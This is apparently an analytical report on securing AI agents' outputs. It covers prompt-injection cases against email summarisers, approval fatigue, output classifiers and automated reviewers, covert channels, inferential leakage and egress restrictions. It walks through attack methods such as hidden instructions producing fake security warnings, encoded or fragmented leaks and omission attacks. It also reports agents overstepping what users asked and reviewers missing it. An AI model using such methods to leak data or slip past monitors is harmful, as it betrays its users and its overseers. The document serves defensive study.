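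The agents could test the method of calculating codes, but they could not easily test the claim about scoring, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Some tried to get round this by leaving behind scripts that would report on the scoring program. Agents accidentally triggered several of their own scripts, which raised false alarms, and then had to post corrections.

Some agents also relied on earlier work without repeating it. When the successor read that its predecessor had already inspected a piece of source code, it concluded that it did not need to. This saves time, but any oversight in the first inspection would have gone unnoticed.

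The board did not verify who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proves only who sent a message, so the claim about strict scoring would still have been wrong if it had been signed.

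Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The agents' messages helped the attack spread, but may not have been the only cause. METR explains that the agents expected the attack to help their shared project and generally tended to help their peers. They also ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks, so many might have reacted in the same way independently. METR's counts are approximate because its team relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse the records.

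### When a second agent catches errors

A company might add another agent to check the first one's work, and some evidence supports this. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents recognised external errors better than they detected and recovered from their own. *The Horizon Gap* describes a widely cited finding that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback do not reliably improve them and sometimes make them worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which self-review is especially bad at finding. If so, better models won't necessarily be better at correcting themselves.

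A checker can also reject good work, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends counting both the errors that a review repairs and the correct answers it spoils. Whether a checker helps depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. For example, a checker might repair 60% of wrong answers but spoil 5% of correct ones. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, it repairs 60 and spoils 45, which reduces the number of wrong answers to 85. If only 20 are wrong, it repairs 12 and spoils 49, which raises the number to 57.

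*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same work and accepting the answer they agree on. If three agents each made mistakes 5% of the time, independently, at least two would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 5%. Agents that use the same model and read the same text are likely to be closer to the second case. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote among answers from the same model improved its running totals only slightly.

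Discussion can make agents less independent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Having each agent record its answer before reading the others' would prevent the first problem but not the second.

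Giving the checker the full record of a run helps it look for evidence, but long records are hard to check. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge each step of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of runs, their ability to find the first error fell more than their accuracy on individual steps. The first error often matters most, because later steps may be correct calculations from a wrong starting point. Checking each important step before the next one depends on it avoids some of this difficulty.

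The checker also needs evidence that the first agent did not produce. If it reads only the mail agent's report that the supplier has confirmed its new account number, it can check the wording and perhaps the number's format, but it will repeat the confirmation even if it is false. If it reads the original email, it may notice that the confirmation came from the same person who requested the change. To verify that the account belongs to the supplier, someone has to call the phone number in the company's existing contract, since a fraudster may have supplied the one in the email.

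## Users who read or approve the output

People usually check an agent's output less thoroughly than they would by phoning a supplier to confirm an invoice. A reader acts on the output, for instance by paying an invoice that the agent labelled overdue. An approver decides whether the agent may act, usually by clicking a button. A clerk may do both in one morning, and she can fail at either one, by believing something false or by approving something she has barely looked at.

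OWASP's list of risks for agents covers both failures under "human-agent trust exploitation". *OWASP ASI09*, a summary of the entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, mentions invented explanations, human-like behaviour that persuades users to disclose secrets, and sensitive actions that go ahead without confirmation.

### Deception through summaries and recommendations

Suppose a fraudster sends the clerk a dull email about delivery times. Formatting hides one paragraph from her but not from the assistant, which reads the underlying text. In that paragraph, the fraudster tells the assistant to end its summary with a warning that someone has broken into her mailbox and a number to call. If the assistant complies, she sees the warning in her company's own software, below an accurate summary of the delivery times. She calls the number and reaches the fraudster. The assistant used only its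 mail-reading tool, so restricting its other tools would not have prevented this.

In July 2025, the researcher Marco Figueroa disclosed an attack of this kind on Google Gemini's email summaries. According to TechSpot, the result was a fake warning about a compromised Gmail account. The email contained no attachment or direct link, so a mail filter looking for those would have found nothing. Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack, according to TechBriefly (2025).

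*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security firm Permiso, describes similar tests on Microsoft Copilot. Copilot refused to summarise an email with a crude planted instruction. When Permiso added ordinary business text around the instruction, the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. The chat pane in Outlook usually ignored the instruction. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal summary. Permiso gives no success rates. Few users would suspect that the same assistant is easier to mislead in one interface than in another.

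In some of these tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into a link in the summary. A user who clicked the link to "verify" her identity would have sent those contents to the attacker. Microsoft finished patching the affected products on 11 March 2026. Five days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws.

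Recommendations can deceive a reader in the same way. Microsoft found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant memories in assistants. Some inserted whole passages of marketing copy, which the assistant may later repeat to the user as its own opinion.

A clerk reading an ordinary fraudulent email can notice the unfamiliar sender and perhaps some odd wording. A summary hides the sender and replaces the wording. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that this matters. People rated 35 fraudulent emails written by language models, and they were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal (a rank correlation of −0.49) or came from a more credible sender (−0.44). An assistant that knows the clerk's suppliers and runs inside her employer's software has both advantages. But these are ratings of emails, not click rates, and they don't show how many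 more people a false summary would deceive.

### How often readers notice

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do tasks using assistants that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate from CVs, producing a medical report and booking travel. Every task contained an attack. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

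When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something. The rate was 20% with a small reminder beside every reply and 25% with a dialog box that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Li and colleagues report that 2.7% correctly identified the attack, but they also give that number for a different measure. They describe three groups of about a hundred people each in the text but list groups of 183, 60 and 60 in the tables, so the differences in rates between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

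Interruptions helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the dialog box. In the travel task, where the assistant had inflated a price to favour one vendor, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The researchers had planted the attacks themselves, but a real product would have to work out which outputs are suspicious before it could interrupt anyone.

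People who had said beforehand that they often double-check AI output noticed the attack about as often as those who had not (8.3% against 8.2%). Among people who missed it, many who had seen reminders or alerts trusted the assistant more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system. Technical professionals shown the disclaimer noticed the attack slightly less often than everyone else shown it (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but with groups of 69 and 114 people, the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

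The paper's explanation is that people consider whether an unsolicited email is safe, but when they have delegated a task, they consider whether it is done. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that received ordinary phishing emails, so it doesn't show that compromised assistants deceive people more often than such emails do.

Sometimes the reply contains no sign that anything went wrong, as in most of the successful Silent Egress attacks. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that a successful injection's visibility in the final reply depended on whether the agent went back to the user's task afterwards. If it did, even a careful user could see only the work they had asked for.

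### The case for human confirmation

Asking users to confirm an action could catch problems that reading the output can't, because they review the action itself before it happens. Confirmation adds little protection, however, unless the approver sees what the agent is actually about to do, understands it, pays attention, and can refuse without too much difficulty.

#### Seeing the real action

In many designs the agent writes the request for approval, so the approver reads the agent's account of the action. An agent that has followed planted instructions can call a change of bank details a "routine correction", or make the request so long that the damaging part doesn't fit in the window. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she can see what is happening without relying on the agent.

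Ordinary code can build the request from the tool call instead. But an accurate request may not help if the agent's explanation stays beside it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled an approver who relies on the agent's text whenever any is visible. A request generated by trusted code did not protect this approver unless the designers also removed the explanation or never displayed it. This result follows almost directly from how the approver was defined, but a busy clerk who reads the agent's explanation and skips the account numbers behaves in much the same way.

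Anthropic made the same choice for the software in Claude Code that approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer never receives the agent's own messages, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of tool calls, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

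#### Understanding it

An approval request can be accurate and still give the user almost no information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs an installation script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, so some reports must belong to both groups. Because the study examined only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often approval works.

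Earlier steps can also change the effect of an action. Suppose the office assistant copies the payroll file into a project folder on Monday and asks on Tuesday to share that folder with a supplier. Each action looks harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the request to share the folder state the combined effect, which here is that the supplier will be able to read the payroll. The request should also repeat the user's original restriction word for word and link to the events behind each claim, so that she doesn't have to work out from a log what happened on Monday.

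#### Paying attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed.

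The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, which hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the requests accumulate. But fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and testers who click through quickly might be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

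The testers were not working on their own projects, and they may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People might take more care with their employer's database. Anthropic also published the study to justify making automated review the default. Anthropic's data from real use also supports automated review, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

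#### Refusing at a tolerable cost

Reading hundreds of permission requests carefully would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so many users stop reviewing them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and rejecting it at that stage wastes less work. The 39% figure shows that users still read some of what they're asked to approve, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some of those rejections must only mean that the user wanted a different approach.

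*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking users about risky ones and forbidding some. It also suggests ways to undo mistakes, so that users needn't catch every problem in advance. This helps much more with an edited file than with a completed bank transfer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies another way to reduce the number of prompts, in which people without a software background write reusable rules in plain language. The clerk might write that the assistant must always ask before changing a supplier's bank details. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in the commercial agents' usability, transparency and user control.

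### Rare and exact confirmations

The evidence so far mostly counts against confirmation requests that are frequent and hard to understand. Defenders of human confirmation can reply that a system should ask rarely, about actions that matter, and that ordinary code should fill in the request from the actual arguments of the tool call. OpenAI does something close to this when it shows a ChatGPT user the exact data that a link would transmit.

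*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the first part of the reply. It treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. If a system asks about every action and its tired user refuses 5% of the dangerous ones, it stops 5% of them. If a second system asks about only half of the dangerous actions (an invented proportion), but seldom enough that its user refuses 17% of those, it stops 8.5% of the total. Both results are poor, and the second system would need other restrictions for the half that no one reviews.

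For the supplier's new account number, the two kinds of request might look like this:

| | Vague request | Exact request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Update supplier record to finish the invoice task" | Replace the supplier's bank account |
| Current account | Not shown | Ends in 2086 |
| New account | Not shown | Ends in 4471 |
| Next payment | Not shown | £18,400, due Friday |
| Source of the new number | "Details verified" | Email from outside the company, received today |
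| Clerk's instruction | Not shown | "Deal with this email about the unpaid invoice" |

The vague request gives the clerk no reason to hesitate. The exact one shows her that the account will change, that she never asked for this, and that the new number came from an email. The software can fill in the source only if it has recorded where the number came from. Otherwise, the request should list the source as unknown and not repeat the assistant's word "verified". The approval must also apply only to the values she saw. If the account number changes after her click, the payments system must require a new approval.

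Anthropic's experiment also counts against this reply. Its testers saw the text of a clearly dangerous command and, even early in a session, approved it about five times out of six. An exact request therefore isn't enough when it looks like the routine ones around it. A change of bank details should have its own screen, which the clerk should see perhaps a few times a month. The Claude Code figures don't measure how well people review requests under those conditions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

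The clerk also can't tell from the exact request whether the account ending in 4471 belongs to the supplier, so she still has to make the telephone call. The payments system can help by holding the change until she records whom she called and at what number. It can also keep the old account in place if she refuses the change, so that the supplier gets its money a day late at worst.

PointGuard AI points out that because a person performs the final, audited action, the agent's influence on that person can disappear from the record. If the transfer goes to a fraudster and the log records only "approved by clerk", the mistake looks like the clerk's alone. The company should keep the request as it appeared on her screen, along with the assistant's messages and the email, so that an investigator can tell whether she ignored a clear warning or never received one.

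## Checks that judge what an output says

Because people miss so much in an agent's outputs, a company can also have software check each output before it reaches a sink. For the office assistant, the software would check the reply to the supplier before the mail system sends it, then pass it, block it or remove part of it.

### What each check reads

The simplest checks search an output for a known secret or for text in a format that secrets usually have. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such safeguards cover, gives the example of Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive content in the data an agent passes to its tools.

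Searching for one exact secret is very accurate. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that looked for a single random string in an agent's outgoing requests, and the guard raised no false alarms. The paper calls this "near-definitional", because a legitimate message would never contain that string. A password made of ordinary words, or a key that the agent legitimately sends to more than one recipient, would be a harder test.

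A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, sorts text into safe and unsafe. A classifier can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance, but it is limited to the categories it was trained on, which are unlikely to cover what a particular company allows its suppliers to know.

Classifiers also differ in how much they read. The previous version of Anthropic's system against jailbreaks examined outputs in isolation, which attackers could exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore describes a new version that reads each response together with the conversation that led to it. The new version also uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests whether similar probes can detect that an agent is about to leak a credential,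 before it has written anything. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't access those activations.

The third kind of check uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether an output is permissible. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs and chose this one because it balanced speed, simple deployment and the ability to work with many different agents. The model receives a description of what the agent's replies should contain and a list of what they must not contain, such as confidential data or claims to abilities the agent lacks. Developers can add a rule by writing a sentence, whereas a trained classifier might need new examples.

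Claude Code's automated reviewer is a check of this kind. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. If a planted file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't receive the file, only the agent's call to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. The disadvantage, Anthropic explains, is that when the agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

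The simplest option is to have no separate check and instruct the agent to restrict its own outputs, for example by asking for consent before it shares personal data. The agent then judges its output with access to the whole context, including anything an attacker has written there.

### False alarms

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which one is harmful. A check that catches 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will almost certainly flag the harmful output, along with about 100 harmless ones. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are genuine is

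*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here, about 1% of alarms are true. Catching every harmful output would barely change this figure, because nearly all alarms come from harmless outputs. Reducing the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.05% would leave about five false alarms for each true one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a probe that uses little compute flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a stronger classifier examines only those. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute required. But the system screens for people seeking dangerous knowledge, so its error rate may not be the same for a different problem, such as deciding whether a payment date belongs in an email to a supplier.

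Claude Code's reviewer also works in two stages. The first is told to err toward blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured how each stage changed the errors.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real oversteps missed (52 cases) | Simulated data thefts missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

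If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the full system would still raise nearly 50 false alarms for each true one. This is tolerable because a false alarm rarely reaches a person. The reviewer sends its refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The software asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of this weakness that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system missed 81.0% of the oversteps and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project without review. Among the 160 actions of the kind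 it does review, it missed 70.3% of the oversteps and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Anthropic's 17% is also uncertain, because it is based on only 52 cases and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### Why these checks can't be complete

The Silent Egress experiments showed that a filter checking each request separately can miss a key the agent sends in pieces. A filter that joins the pieces might catch it, but there are theoretical reasons why no filter of this type can catch everything.

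#### Codes and fragments

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic censorship, which looks for a pattern, from semantic censorship, which judges what a text means. They apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. A check therefore can't always tell whether code written by an agent is malicious. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, though detecting malware is hard in practice too.

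The paper's second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code its instructions describe, and that an encoded secret is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it. Some reversible code turns a forbidden text, such as a line from the payroll, into a permitted one, such as "See you on Tuesday". If the recipient might know that code, "See you on Tuesday" might be the payroll line in encoded form, so the filter has to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

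Models in 2023 often made mistakes when they encoded text, but an agent that can run programs can have a program do the encoding. In a prompt injection, the recipient knows the code because he chose it. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues has two important limits, though. First, it applies only to checks that read the output alone. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover checks that also read the input, and they didn't consider checks that use the model's internal activations. Second, it rules out only certainty. No working filter tries to block "See you on Tuesday" just because it means something else in some code, and a filter that stops uncoded leaks may still stop most leaks.

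A check that reads the input might find the instruction to encode the output. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof does not show that this is true of every commercial model. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally infeasible.

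An attacker can also collect harmless fragments in separate conversations and put them together, which *LLM Censorship* calls a mosaic prompt. At the extreme, even a filter that permits only two replies lets a secret out, because the attacker can have one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the secret one binary digit at a time. This works only if the input filter lets the instructions through. In less extreme versions, the attacker must already know how the fragments fit together.

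Even a single permitted reply can convey one bit, because the agent can either send it or not. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists many less obvious ways to hide data, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, the order of fields in a record, the choice between synonyms, and the timing of messages. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, aims to slow leakage until it is useless to the attacker rather than eliminate it. At one bit per message, leaking a 256-bit key takes 256 messages, so limiting the number of messages helps even if no one can decipher the hidden data. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a similar method that keeps a running total of what a conversation has leaked, but it has been tested only on a small synthetic benchmark.

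#### Answers that add up

Suppose a manager asks the office assistant for the sales team's total pay in March, when the team had six members, and in April, when it had five. Neither total is confidential, and the assistant has encoded nothing in them. But if nobody else's pay changed, the difference between the totals is the monthly salary of the person who left.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who works this way an inferential adversary. Such an adversary succeeds by learning a fact, whether or not the model ever states it. They measure the leakage as

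*p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>),

where *p* is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. Multiplying by *p*<sub>after</sub> means that a rise from 10% to 90% counts for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and used the ones that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model split each question into innocuous ones, asked a larger model those, and combined its answers. Llama Guard screened both the questions sent to the larger model and the answers it returned. For comparison, the researchers also ran PAIR, a jailbreak method that keeps rewording a forbidden question until the model answers it.

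With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, and set off the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. These models and this version of Llama Guard are now old, but a better filter would not necessarily prevent more leakage, because the individual questions were harmless.

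The paper proposes limiting the expected leakage of every answer to some amount *ε*. If the worst possible answer leaks *L*, the system gives its real answer with probability *t* = *ε*/*L* (or always, if *L* is no more than *ε*) and otherwise returns an empty reply. Over *k* questions, the total leakage is at most *kε*, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. Suppose *L* is 0.5 and the company will tolerate a total leakage of 0.5 over ten questions. Ignoring the extra term, *ε* is 0.05 and *t* is 0.1, so all users, including honest ones, get an empty reply to nine questions in ten on average.

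Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off for any mechanism that bounds leakage as they define it. The trade-off is most severe when honest users want to know the same things as the adversary, and much less severe when they don't. A company could therefore apply the limit only to sensitive subjects such as pay, but it would have to recognise every question that could help reveal pay, including the one about how many people work in sales.

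Leaks are harder to prevent when a system uses several agents. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that limiting what each agent in a chain reveals about its own data does not impose the same limit on the whole chain. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies secrets that no single agent holds but an attacker can work out by questioning several. In its experiments, the attacker was given a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate the worst case.

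### When the attacker controls the conversation

The attacks on Jane's agent, which holds Mark's diagnosis, test whether an agent can police its own actions. Shim and colleagues argue that if a model has to determine from a conversation whether its own action discloses private data, and the attacker controls that conversation, then "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". The attacker only has to keep the model from detecting that the privacy rule applies.

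The researchers tested three sets of instructions produced by SPR, a system that simulates attackers and defenders and improves each side's instructions in turn. Agents following the second set, which required an identity check and then consent, leaked a lot of information when the person asking disguised the request. The researchers disguised requests using three new strategies, none of them a prompt injection.

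The first strategy presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. The second gets the agent to disclose information by deleting text. Emily prepares a page that mixes true and invented entries about Mark, and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent deletes the invented entries, which leaves only the true ones. It has written nothing confidential, so a check for secrets in its words finds none, but Emily must know enough to include the true entries among her guesses. In the third strategy, a message contains a request for a one-word reply and a separate page contains instructions to give the details, so the agent doesn't connect the request with the disclosure.

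The table gives the share of protected items leaked, and the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Defence | SPR's later attack | Shared document | Omission | Separate channels | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR instructions, first version | 3.6% | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| SPR instructions, second version | 3.0% | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| SPR instructions, third version | 1.7% | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
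| Separate model checking outgoing data | 18.6% | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

As SPR refined its instructions, they got better at stopping the attacks it had already found, but both later versions leaked more than the first under all three new strategies. A defence that moved the judgement to a separate model leaked more than half of the items under each new strategy and still prevented three-quarters of the harmless tasks.

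#### FlowSeal

FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, uses ordinary code instead of the model for most of the decision. Each sensitive record has an owner label taken from the system that stores it. The code intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. It allows the call if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a forbidden list. For any other recipient, it works out which protected records the agent might be drawing on and uses a content checker.

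The checker is a language model that receives only those records and the proposed output, which it labels "safe" or "blocked". Having the records lets it recognise a paraphrase of them. It doesn't receive the conversation, so it isn't exposed to Emily's story about joint work, though she can still influence the proposed output through the agent. The agent can also request the owner's permission to share particular records.

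Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient through an intercepted call only if the checker wrongly returns "safe". When they replaced the checker with a rule that always returned "safe", leakage under the shared-document strategy rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that always returned "blocked", leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The checker sometimes misses paraphrases, and the researchers expect that an attacker could split a fact across several writes that each look harmless.

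FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of items, but its 72.4% utility was measured only on tasks that required no private data. A separate test measured how often agents disclosed records when the request was legitimate and the owner would consent if asked, as Mark might if his new psychiatrist needed the diagnosis. FlowSeal's agent disclosed the records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often.

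The researchers also tested FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where leakage through omission was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could have missed paraphrases.

The study excludes prompt injection on the grounds that recent models resist it better and other tools can filter it. It also says that an injected agent might disclose data without invoking the defence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the code intercepts every outgoing call. Until someone tests FlowSeal against prompt injection, its low leakage rates apply only to attackers who persuade the agent through ordinary requests.

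### What these checks are good for

Accidental leaks are the easiest to catch. An assistant that attaches the whole payment record to a reply by mistake doesn't disguise it, so the arguments about codes and fragments don't apply. An exact search for the company's own keys takes little computation and raises almost no false alarms. A model that reads the supplier's question alongside the reply could also detect that the clerk's note about cash was not part of the answer.

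These checks mainly increase the effort an attacker needs to succeed. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and none found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The impossibility proofs don't contradict this result, because they don't establish how long an attacker would need to get past the checks.

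An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, gives some idea of how much an automated reviewer protects agents against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The comparison is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, although the two modes may differ in other ways.

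Attackers can also adapt. In a separate test, Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's reviewer, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Across disclosed and withheld attacks combined, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has since classed data theft as something the reviewer should refuse even when the user has asked for it. This addresses the reviewer's tendency to interpret a user's consent too broadly, but the reviewer still has to recognise the action as data theft.

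## Limits on the form and destination of outputs

A deterministic restriction is a rule enforced by ordinary code, without relying on a model's judgement. Most of these rules limit where an output can go or what form it can take. For example, a few lines of code can compare an address with a list, and an attacker can't mislead that check the way he can mislead a model that reviews an agent's actions. Such rules work equally well against planted instructions and honest mistakes, but they also block legitimate work that nobody thought to permit.

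### Five restrictions, from loose to tight

The order in this table is only rough, because the restrictions cover different sinks and a company can combine them.

| Restriction | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves | Work it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed destinations only | Direct leaks to unknown servers and mailboxes | Leaks to an allowed recipient, or through an allowed site that forwards requests | Research on unfamiliar sites; replies to new suppliers |
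| No automatic loading of images | Leaks that occur when a program displays a reply | Links that the user clicks; requests by the agent's own tools | Replies illustrated with pictures from the web |
| Fixed output format | Whole files and free text in a message | False values; data encoded in the permitted fields | Explanations and negotiation |
| Choice from a short list | Almost everything except a bad choice | A wrong choice; a few bits of data per choice | Any task whose answers nobody listed in advance |
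| No outgoing traffic | Leaks over the network | False answers; corrupted files and memory | Live search, email and online payments |

A list of destinations can also restrict the type of request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows settings that let a Codex developer choose which domains the agent may contact and which HTTP methods it may use, such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which submits data. Allowing only GET stops the agent from submitting most forms, but it doesn't stop leaks, because the address in a GET request can also carry data. The lists can also have gaps, as EchoLeak and SalesBleed showed.

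Few office tasks need images from outside servers, so blocking them disrupts little work. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 that images could be used to leak data. He recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft generally blocked images in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI later added a check on each image in ChatGPT instead, a choice Willison calls "a bit weird" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

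A block on malicious images has to cover every program that displays the agent's output. PromptArmor, a security firm, describes an identity-verification app that refused to display a reply containing a malicious image. When someone opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image, which sent the customer's data to the attacker.

With a fixed format, the office assistant could answer suppliers only by filling in an invoice number, a status and a payment date. Neither the payroll file nor the clerk's note about cash would fit in those fields. But a supplier who asked why the money was late would get a date and no explanation. Limiting an agent to a short list of possible outputs is stricter still. If it can only sort mail into four folders, an attacker who controls it completely can do little more than misfile messages.

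### OpenAI's public-address check

Lists of trusted sites have two weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at an approved domain and end at an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than a list can cover, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, and users may get used to clicking through them.

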